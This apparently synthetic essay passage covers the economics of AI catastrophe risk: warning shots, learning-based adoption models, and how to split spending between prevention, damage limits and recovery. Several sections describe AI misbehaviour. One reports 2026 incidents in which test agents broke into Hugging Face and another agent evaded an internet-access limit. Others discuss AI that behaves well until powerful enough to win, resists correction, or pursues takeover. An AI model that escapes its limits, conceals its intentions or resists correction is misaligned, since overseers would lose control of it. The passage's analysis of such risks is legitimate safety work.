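Suppose the tournament had added one more threshold by asking experts for the chance that AI kills more than half of humanity. An answer of 5.5 percent or more would guarantee an expected loss of at least 4.9 percent, which is enough to rule out adoption. But no answer could justify adoption, because the catastrophes below that threshold might all kill just under half. A survey should therefore ask directly for the average death toll and use several thresholds to check that the answers are consistent.

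Each respondent would need to answer all of the following, for the same future and the same dates:

- If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, what is the chance that it kills at least 1, 10, 50 and 90 percent of people, and the chance that it kills everyone? Slow deaths should count as well as sudden ones.
- If AI kills at least 1 percent of people, what share does it kill on average?
- How much poorer would the survivors be after five years, and after fifty?
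- What is the chance that people permanently lose control of their future without mass deaths, and how much of a good future would that destroy?
- How many people would die from other catastrophes with this AI, and how many without it?

The organisers should then calculate an expected loss for each respondent before averaging, and publish the individual answers so that others can combine them differently.

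## Would a smaller catastrophe help prevent a larger one?

Jones's second model does not allow for learning, because the planner decides once and any catastrophe follows immediately. If society instead adopts AI in steps, people who survive an early disaster can change what they do next. Writers on AI risk use the term *warning shot* for a smaller disaster that reveals a danger early enough for society to respond. A model with a binary extinction term cannot represent one. Even a model that runs month by month, like Gan's model of a laboratory under a regulator, has no warning shots if its only catastrophe is an irreversible loss of control.

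### The value of stopping after a warning

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI is dangerous, and society deploys it in two stages. Dangerous AI has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in each stage. Of these catastrophes, 70 percent are partial and the rest kill everyone. Safe AI never causes a catastrophe, so a partial catastrophe in the first stage proves that the AI is dangerous.

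The table compares a society that continues regardless with one that gives up AI after a partial catastrophe.

| First stage | Chance | Extinction risk if society continues | Extinction risk if society stops after a partial catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Partial catastrophe | 4.2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Nothing happens | 94% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Total | 100% | 3.4% | 3.1% |

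Stopping prevents only about a ninth of the extinction risk. More than half of the risk comes in the first stage, before any warning, and most of the rest follows a first stage in which nothing happened.

The benefit is larger if the danger lasts longer. Over ten stages, the extinction risk is 12.2 percent for the society that continues and 5.8 percent for the one that stops. The risk for the society that stops stays below 6 percent however many stages there are, because only 30 percent of first catastrophes are extinctions.

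The option to stop can also change whether the planner starts. Suppose each partial catastrophe kills 20 percent of people, and AI brings 10 percent growth if society gets through both stages. With gamma = 2, a planner who must commit to both stages in advance faces an expected loss of 4.93 percent, slightly above Jones's cutoff (4.88 percent before rounding), and refuses AI. A planner who can stop after a warning faces an expected loss of 4.65 percent, including the growth that the survivors give up, and goes ahead. The option to stop changes the first decision here only because the planner is very close to the cutoff.

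### How much a quiet period proves

A first stage without a catastrophe is also evidence. Dangerous AI gets through it 70 percent of the time and safe AI always does, so the chance that the AI is dangerous falls to

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) = 15 percent

How society should use this kind of evidence depends on how it arises. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), it arrives as time passes. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. If the new technology is harmful, a disaster eventually reveals this, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

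In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to 8 percent, and after 40 years to 3 percent. The damage in each sector is between one and five times what the sector produces, and half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. If that technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, no sector switches for about 18 years under the planner's rule. The least dangerous sectors then switch first, and the last one switches after about 40 years.

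If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption in this model because the damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay matters relatively little. When the damage in a sector is smaller than what the new technology produces there, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

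Acemoglu and Lensman also find that any chance of large damage lengthens the delay, even if the expected damage is small. Unlike in the one-shot model, where only the average loss share mattered, the spread of severities matters here too, because the planner can avoid being stuck with the worst outcomes by waiting.

Joshua Gans questions the assumption that time alone reveals the danger of AI. In Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes them more likely to notice it. If they can easily abandon AI once they see harm, learning sooner is a reason to adopt it faster.

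Suppose that in Gans's two-period model, AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4 in each period, with the second period counting for 90 percent as much as the first. A planner who could learn nothing would use AI only if the chance of harm were below 25 percent. If using AI reveals whether it is harmful and the planner can then stop, the limit rises to 39 percent.

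If adoption is irreversible, learning makes an optimist more careful and can make a pessimist bolder. At a 20 percent chance of harm, the planner adopts 69 percent of the AI in the first period instead of all of it. At 26 percent, a planner who could learn nothing would refuse AI, but one who can learn adopts almost half of it to find out more. (Gans's 2024 manuscript has slips in two of its formulas, so these figures come directly from its payoff equations.)

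Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can learn from because they survive them. His case for faster adoption weakens as extinction makes up a larger share of catastrophes. In the two-stage example, the first stage serves as an experiment, but it has a 1.8 percent chance of causing extinction, which would leave no one to learn from it.

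A regulator may not know which account of learning is right. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) looks for rules that do as well as possible in the worst case, whatever the learning process is. It finds that combining a fixed tax on risky research with a strict limit on the amount of experimentation achieves this.

### Catastrophes already on their way

A period without a catastrophe is less reassuring if catastrophes take time to appear. In Liski and Salanié (2026), *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, society triggers a catastrophe by passing an unknown threshold, but finds out only when the catastrophe arrives. They compare this to skating on thin ice, where a skater can still turn back after the ice starts to crack, and the harm depends on how far from shore the skater is when it breaks. Unlike a skater who sees the crack, the planner in the model cannot tell when the threshold has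 been passed.

The *legacy of the past* is the chance that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe. It falls as time passes without a catastrophe, and it is higher after a recent, rapid advance than after a slow one. In the two-stage example, if half of all catastrophes take longer than one stage to appear, a first stage without one lowers the estimated danger only to 17.5 percent instead of 15. There is also a 3 percent chance that a catastrophe is already on its way and will occur even if society stops at once.

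The best response to a high legacy depends on whether cutting back would limit the damage. If it would not, the planner becomes fatalistic and takes the benefits while they last. In Liski and Salanié's example of a pandemic that might cause the health system to collapse, this planner lets infections settle at 50 units if sure no collapse is coming, and at 110 if sure one is. If cutting back would help a lot, the planner starts with a strict lockdown and relaxes it as time passes without a collapse.

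The fatalistic case covers an extinction that nobody could stop once it was triggered. If a failure's harm instead depends on how much of the economy AI runs, people could still limit the harm by reducing their dependence on AI before the failure happened. Including partial catastrophes can therefore change the advice to a planner who fears that a catastrophe has already been triggered.

Liski and Salanié's model has no warning shots, because the catastrophe ends the model. It also assumes that a long enough period without a catastrophe is evidence of safety, which may be wrong for AI. If the first systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe, a quiet first stage is no evidence about stronger ones, and the estimate should stay at 20 percent. Some AI systems might also behave well until they are powerful enough to win. If half of the dangerous systems would do this, they make up 59 percent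 of the remaining danger after a quiet first stage.

### Reasons a warning might fail

If one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage, as Soares expects, the first serious failure might also be the last. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that warnings may become rarer as AI systems get better at strategy, whether or not they have become safer. An early warning is more useful than a late one because the system that caused it is easier to control and researchers have longer to respond.

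*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the old assumption that there would be no meaningful warnings now looks weaker. AI systems are much better at some tasks than others, and progress may be slow or stall. A system good enough at some things to attempt a takeover might therefore fail because it is bad at others.

Society may still not respond to a smaller catastrophe. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer*, an event will change minds only if it comes early enough, makes a strong impression, happens suddenly and is unexpected. If harms build up slowly, people may get used to them.

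People can get used to near misses, a process known as the normalisation of deviance. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* points out that investigators of major accidents usually find many earlier warnings. Nothing terrible followed those warnings at the time, and people had reasons to ignore them. On this view, an AI failure that does little harm could make people more confident that they can handle the next one.

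A response can also make things worse. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* uses Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, as an example of a shock that prompted institutions to act when forecasts alone had not. By 1959, two years after the Soviet launch, the US National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled. But the United States responded to Sputnik by competing harder, and a frightening demonstration of what AI can do could similarly persuade governments to build more of it.

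Tan finds a similar effect in his model of a race between two developers. A warning shot doesn't slow them unless it changes what they stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to make developers pay for damage. If each side thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, the warning speeds up the race. In the two-stage example, suppose society ignores a partial catastrophe and then races, doubling the chance of a catastrophe in the second stage to 60 percent. The total extinction risk then rises from 3.4 to 3.8 percent.

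The deaths in a smaller catastrophe count as a loss even if the survivors respond perfectly. A partial catastrophe that kills 20 percent of people and leads the survivors to avoid a second stage with an expected loss of 13 percent lowers total welfare. A much smaller disaster might prevent more harm than it causes. A large one might too, if the planner is very patient and expects the population to recover. But a near miss could provide the same information without killing anyone.

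### Nuclear accidents and pandemics

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but a presidential commission reported within seven months, and by the end of the year the US nuclear industry had set up an institute to inspect plants and share lessons. These measures did not prevent the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986, which happened in the Soviet Union in a different kind of reactor. Later that year, governments agreed on a convention to notify each other quickly of nuclear accidents.

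A strong response can still be misdirected. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed eight reactors within months and the rest by 2023. It burned more coal than it would have if they had kept running, and air pollution from coal kills people every year.

Some lessons from nuclear power concern what to do before an accident. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals that AI developers be required to show that certain risks are below a set level, and that they decide in advance which events they must report. Deciding this in advance would make it harder to dismiss an incident after it happens.

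South Korea's experience with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) may be the best example of a small disaster helping a country prepare for a larger one. An outbreak there in 2015 killed 38 people. The government then changed the law so that laboratories could quickly use new tests in an emergency, and in early 2020 the country tested for COVID-19 much sooner and more widely than most others. Countries without a recent outbreak could have learned from South Korea's experience, but many did much less to prepare.

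Liski and Salanié note that Sweden was relatively lenient towards COVID-19 while Finland and Norway suppressed it early, although the three countries had similar health systems and values. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the pandemic to argue that humanity responds badly to shocks. It says that people need to start mobilising now to benefit from any warning about AI.

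These examples are too few to show how often warnings work, but they suggest that people learn most from disasters that happen near them. This is a particular problem for AI, because a country that has learned from a disaster could still be harmed by a system built in a country that hasn't.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

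Both companies then paused some of their training. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said the same month that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, and AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model on 3 September.

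On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around a limit on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved software tools. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved a release planned for October. This response was stronger than the first, but it took a second failure to prompt it.

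Some industry leaders also called for a slower pace. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

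On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes it as a one-page document with no enforceable federal requirements. The accord calls for companies to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to check that they fix problems. That month the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents.

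The US government did not want a slowdown. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises the terms of the White House's industry accord as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving companies to police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

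The companies that signed the accord have since set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on 3 December to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. These steps could make another incident less likely or easier to detect, but none limits how fast the companies may develop AI.

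Tan's model fits the accord better than it fits the pauses. The accord has no enforceable penalties, so it does little to change what a company gains by going first. The pauses, however, show that companies in a race will sometimes give up time after a warning even when no law forces them to. The first pauses lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence that a developer would give up its lead for years.

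How much the incidents should worry people depends on how they interpret them. If break-ins like these are three times as likely when AI is dangerous as when it is safe, someone who put the chance of danger at 20 percent should raise it to 43 percent. Someone who sees them as ordinary security mistakes, equally likely either way, should stay at 20 percent. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) cites both OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident and the commission on Three Mile Island, and its title suggests the danger of seeing such incidents as ordinary.

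None of these incidents killed anyone, so they are a poor test of how governments would respond to mass deaths. They were sudden, but they probably made a much weaker impression on most people than a disaster with thousands of victims would. IANS reports the view that a major AI-related disruption could lead to stricter regulation and more scrutiny from Congress.

People would not necessarily learn more about losing control of AI from a deadlier event, though. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, governments would learn that people can misuse AI and might restrict who has access to it. Those restrictions would do little about an AI that acts against its developer's wishes, the danger that the break-ins at Hugging Face revealed more directly.

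## How should spending be divided between prevention, damage limits and recovery?

Besides accepting or refusing AI risk, society can pay to lower the chance of a catastrophe, the number of people it kills, or the time survivors need to rebuild. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much to spend on lowering the chance of a catastrophe.

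He compares AI with COVID-19. Americans gave up about 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), mainly by cutting back economic activity, to fight a disease that killed around 0.3 percent of people. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. At the usual value of a statistical life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth more than a year's GDP per person. If that risk falls within the next two decades, this value justifies spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, provided the spending eliminates the risk.

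### How much safety the money buys

In the model, each person has an income of 1, spends a share s of it on safety and consumes the rest. A one-time catastrophe may come at the end of the period, which lasts ten years in the main case. Its probability p(s) falls as people spend more. Anyone who survives has a remaining lifetime worth V in utility, so each person maximises

u(1 − s) + (1 − p(s)) · β · V

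where β discounts the future. At the best s, the utility lost by spending slightly more equals the gain from a slightly lower risk:

u′(c) = −p′(s) · β · V

Rearranging this first-order condition gives

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life, β · V, is measured in years of consumption. Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 percent for the risk and 180 for the value of life ($10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000). Their product is 1.8 percent.

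The full calculation needs an assumption about how much spending can reduce the risk. In the main case, the risk is 1 percent without any spending, and no amount of money can lower it below 0.5 percent. Spending a whole year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 percent. With gamma = 2, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

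The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. More effective spending can also lower the best share. If spending a year's GDP removed 80 percent of the avoidable risk instead of 50, the share would drop from 15.8 to 12.5 percent, because less money would be needed to remove most of that risk.

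Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including an extinction risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the simulations, it was best to spend nothing because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Spending nothing is also best when the risk is 0.1 percent and the other values are the same as in the main case.

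### A problem with the 15.8 percent

These shares look much too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs each American about $134,000. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

The mismatch seems to arise because the March 2025 draft counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year's lost consumption as the cost. Counting all ten years' cost cuts the benefit per dollar of cost to a tenth. The best level of spending is then zero at a 1 percent risk, and it would also be zero in most of the simulations. The quick estimate falls from 1.8 percent to 0.18 percent.

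The reported shares are still useful because they are correct for risks ten times as large. With the cost counted in full, people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP if the risk is 10 percent. If the risk is 5 percent, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, they should spend 8.3 percent. So very large spending is justified only if the risk is several percent, whereas Jones concludes that 1 percent is enough.

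In slides from August 2025, Jones says it is straightforward to justify spending a more modest third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion a year. Over ten years this would cost about $3,000 per American, which is worth paying if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.03 percentage points. Under the main case's assumptions about effectiveness, it would lower the risk by 0.012 points if the initial risk were 1 percent and by 0.06 points if it were 5 percent. The first $100 billion might reduce the risk by more, since researchers would presumably try the most promising ideas first, but nobody has measured this.

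### Each person's risk, and everyone's future

Jones describes this version of the model as selfish because people in it value only their own lives. A person's own chance of dying is 10 percent under either a 10 percent chance of extinction or a 20 percent chance of losing half of humanity. So, with costs counted in full, both risks justify spending 15.8 percent of GDP, if money is equally effective against them.

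The model therefore applies to partial catastrophes with little change. Survivors may be poorer or live in a more dangerous world, however, so V should be lower for them. This makes avoiding the catastrophe worth more than the death toll alone suggests. People may also face unequal risks, so someone with a well-stocked house in the country would pay less to prevent a pandemic than someone in a crowded city.

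Jones's term for future generations doesn't carry over in this way, because he adds their welfare to V and a catastrophe destroys both. In his example, the future population is as large as the present one and each future life is worth twice an average American's remaining years. That triples the value at stake and raises the best level of spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

Extinction destroys all of that future welfare, but how much a disaster that kills half of humanity destroys depends on whether the population recovers. If it recovers soon, future generations lose little and the best share stays near 15.8 percent. If it stays at half its former size forever, the disaster destroys half of the future welfare but is twice as likely as extinction, so the best share returns to 29.5 percent. Anyone who counts future people therefore needs to estimate recovery separately from deaths.

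### What would people pay to remove the risk entirely?

Growiec and Prettner, who revised their paper in April 2026, reach even larger sums. They divide the path to catastrophe into four steps. An AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people arrives with probability p₁, takes over the main decisions with probability p₂, and has the wrong goals with probability p₃. If its goals start out right, there is still a probability p₄ that it will resist correction when circumstances change. The chance of doom is

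p₁ · p₂ · p₃ + p₁ · p₂ · (1 − p₃) · p₄

which is 19 percent if every step has a probability of one half. Safety research acts mainly on the last two steps.

Growiec and Prettner describe five ways things could go wrong. The AI's goal may give no weight to people, or it may leave out something they need, such as fresh water. The goal may also include something lethal, such as a microbe useful for producing energy. The side effects of rapid growth may build up, or the AI may stop working and leave people unable to run the economy. The last case is the only one in which Growiec and Prettner leave open whether people could recover, so it is the one where stores of food and simple tools would most clearly help.

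The planner counts welfare per person. In the main case, gamma is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent, and AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. Under these assumptions, the planner accepts AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. The limit is 45 percent with log utility and about 0.001 percent with gamma = 2.

The 0.28 percent limit depends heavily on how the model values life. Utility reaches zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. Measuring American consumption in dollars and setting subsistence at $1 a year gives roughly the same ratio. With gamma = 1.5, this ratio makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's work. Using Jones's value, with everything else unchanged, would raise the limit to about 16 percent.

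Growiec and Prettner's results on willingness to pay are more robust because they use log utility, which makes the subsistence level matter less. Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction immediately and, if it doesn't, a 1 percent chance of causing it 50 years later. Across all the growth and discount rates they try, people would give up at least 12 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to remove both risks. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, they would give up 25 percent. Using Jones's value of life would lower these figures to 7.5 and 20 percent.

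These amounts are the most people would pay for complete safety, which no available measure provides. Growiec and Prettner don't model how much safety a given budget buys, so their conclusion that the world spends far too little also needs evidence that more spending would reduce the risk. They contrast their results with an estimate of about $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, which is now badly out of date.

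Maximizing average welfare also leads to a strange budget. The planner would spend nothing on a vaccine that cut a pandemic's death toll from half of humanity to a quarter, but almost any amount on a shelter that kept the last thousand people alive. Growiec and Prettner point out that their results also cover total welfare if the discount rate is adjusted for population growth. This adjustment works only if the choice about AI doesn't affect population growth, so it fails for a disaster that kills part of the population.

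### When one good project rules out another

The discussion so far has covered spending on a single risk. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) considers several risks and shows that funding every project whose benefit exceeds its cost is the wrong rule when the projects are large.

Paying for one large project leaves people poorer, so the next sacrifice hurts more. Removing one catastrophe also makes the future richer on average, which lowers the benefit of protecting future consumption from another. Let w be the willingness to pay to remove a catastrophe, and τ the share of consumption that removing it actually costs. Martin and Pindyck convert both into utility:

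B = (1 − w)^(1−gamma) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−gamma) − 1

The best set of projects is the one with the highest score, where the score is

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

Benefits add, while costs multiply. With log utility the ordinary rule works after all, but with gamma above 1 it can go wrong.

In one of their examples, gamma is 2 and there are three catastrophes. Removing the first is worth half of consumption and costs a third, so its benefit B is 1 and its cost K is 0.5. Removing each of the others is worth three eighths and costs a fifth, so B is 0.6 and K is 0.25. Removing the first alone scores 1.33, and removing all three scores 1.37. The best plan is to remove only the second and third, which scores 1.41. Funding the best single project and then adding the next best would miss this plan, because the best single project is removing the first catastrophe.

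Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes*, apply the rule to rough figures for seven real dangers. With gamma = 2, each is worth removing on its own, but the best plan leaves out climate change and earthquakes. With gamma = 4, the plan includes climate change and leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. In their example of a mega-virus and nuclear terrorism, people would give up 27 percent of consumption to avoid one alone and 15 percent to avoid the other alone, but only 36 percent, rather than the combined 42 percent, to avoid both.

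#### Two AI projects

Preventing extinction and preventing mass-casualty disasters can be treated as two separate projects in the same way. Suppose people would give up 40 percent of consumption to remove the risk of extinction by AI, and 20 percent to remove the risk of an AI-designed pandemic that kills many people but leaves survivors. Each project costs 15 percent of consumption, and gamma is 2.

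| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.00 |
| Remove the pandemic risk only | 1.06 |
| Remove both risks, as separate projects | 1.38 |
| Remove the extinction risk only | 1.42 |
| Remove both with one project that costs 20% | 1.53 |

The pandemic project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but it isn't worth adding to the extinction project. It would have to cost less than 13 percent of consumption. This stricter test matters little for a measure worth many times its cost, as screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences might be.

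The last row covers work that reduces both dangers, such as making AI systems refuse to harm people. Martin and Pindyck treat related catastrophes as one. The shared project is the better choice here because people pay for it only once.

Extinction fits their 2015 model imperfectly, since the model assumes that catastrophes destroy consumption and can happen repeatedly. In Jones's framework, each of the two projects can raise the value of the other. Preventing a pandemic in 20 years is worth less if there is a 10 percent chance that everyone will be dead by then, so removing that chance raises the value of pandemic prevention by about 11 percent. Jones notes that other extinction risks would enter his model in this way, through the discount factor β.

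### Spending that a binary term makes worthless

The COVID spending with which Jones begins was meant to limit deaths from a pandemic that had already started and that most of humanity was always going to survive. A model in which every catastrophe kills everyone could not have justified any of that spending, because it doesn't allow for a catastrophe with fewer deaths. For the same reason, it assigns no value to vaccine factories, stored food or manual controls for power stations.

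Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that AI causes extinction and a 10 percent chance that it causes a disaster that kills 30 percent of people. The expected loss is 5 percent of humanity. One programme would cut the extinction risk by a tenth, and another would halve the deaths in the smaller disaster. The first lowers the expected loss by 0.2 percentage points and the second by 1.5. At $10 million a life, the first is worth $20,000 per person and the second $150,000. A planner using a model that represents catastrophe only as extinction would still put all the money into the first.

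Setting the probability of extinction equal to the expected loss corrects the binary model for decisions about adopting AI. The model then gives the right expected loss, but it still doesn't show whether a dollar would reduce that loss more by lowering the chance of the disaster or by lowering its death toll.

### Halving the chance or halving the damage

Halving the probability of a partial catastrophe is as good as halving its severity if harm is proportional to severity, the planner cares only about the expected loss, and both measures cost the same. The table shows what happens when harm isn't proportional to severity, assuming each catastrophe has a 10 percent chance and gamma is 2.

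| Catastrophe | Expected loss | With the probability halved | With the severity halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills 40% of people | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Kills 10%, and the survivors give up AI | 1.4% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Halves everyone's consumption | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Kills everyone (discount rate of 2%) | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Kills everyone (discount rate of 0.05%) | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |

In the second row, prevention is better because part of the harm doesn't depend on the number of deaths. Survivors who abandon AI lose its benefits whether the disaster killed 5 percent of people or 10 percent. In the third row, which compares utility with today's level and leaves out growth, limiting the damage is better because losing the second quarter of their consumption hurts people more than losing the first.

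The last two rows show the largest differences, because halving the severity there means that half of humanity survives and the population then closes the gap at 2 percent a year. For a patient planner, turning certain extinction into a recoverable collapse removes nearly all of the loss. A binary model leaves out this option too.

A planner who considers twice as many deaths more than twice as bad would also favour limiting the damage. If harm instead grows with deaths raised to the power 0.84, as in Rheinberger's experiment on road accidents, halving the deaths removes only 44 percent of the harm. Halving the probability is then better, because it removes half the expected harm.

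#### Dividing the budget

When survivors rebuild, the expected loss is the product of three factors: the probability of the disaster, the share of people it kills, and the fraction of that loss that remains after recovery. A planner should put each dollar where it cuts one of these factors by the largest percentage. Suppose a disaster has a 10 percent chance of killing 40 percent of people. Lowering the death toll to 30 percent (a cut of a quarter) reduces the expected loss more than lowering the probability to 8 percent (a cut of a fifth).

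Success with one factor also reduces the value of working on the others. Halving the probability of this disaster lowers the expected loss from 4 to 2 percent. Halving the deaths as well lowers it only from 2 to 1 percent. This is a reason to stop spending on prevention when it becomes expensive, but it can still make sense to spend on both prevention and limiting deaths, since the first few measures of each kind are probably the cheapest.

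The best way to spend on recovery depends on the discount rate. Suppose survivors have a 10 percent chance of never recovering and otherwise close 2 percent of the remaining gap in production each year. With a discount rate of 2 percent, doubling the speed of recovery cuts the loss by 27 percent, while halving the chance of failure cuts it by 5 percent. With a discount rate of 0.05 percent, faster recovery cuts the loss by only 9 percent, while halving the chance of failure cuts it by 40 percent. A planner with a high discount rate should therefore spend on things that restore production quickly, such as spare transformers, while one with a low rate should give more priority to seeds and technical knowledge that could survive for centuries.

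The best split also depends on the source of the danger. Protective equipment works against a pathogen whether it came from a terrorist using AI, a laboratory accident or nature, so its value doesn't depend only on forecasts about AI. It would do much less against a hostile AI that could look for survivors and change its methods, so prevention deserves a larger share of the money spent on that threat.

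Damage limits could also make developers less careful. In Gan's model, racing laboratories speed up when they would lose less in a catastrophe. If damage limits halved the deaths from a disaster but made it twice as likely, the expected number of deaths would stay the same.
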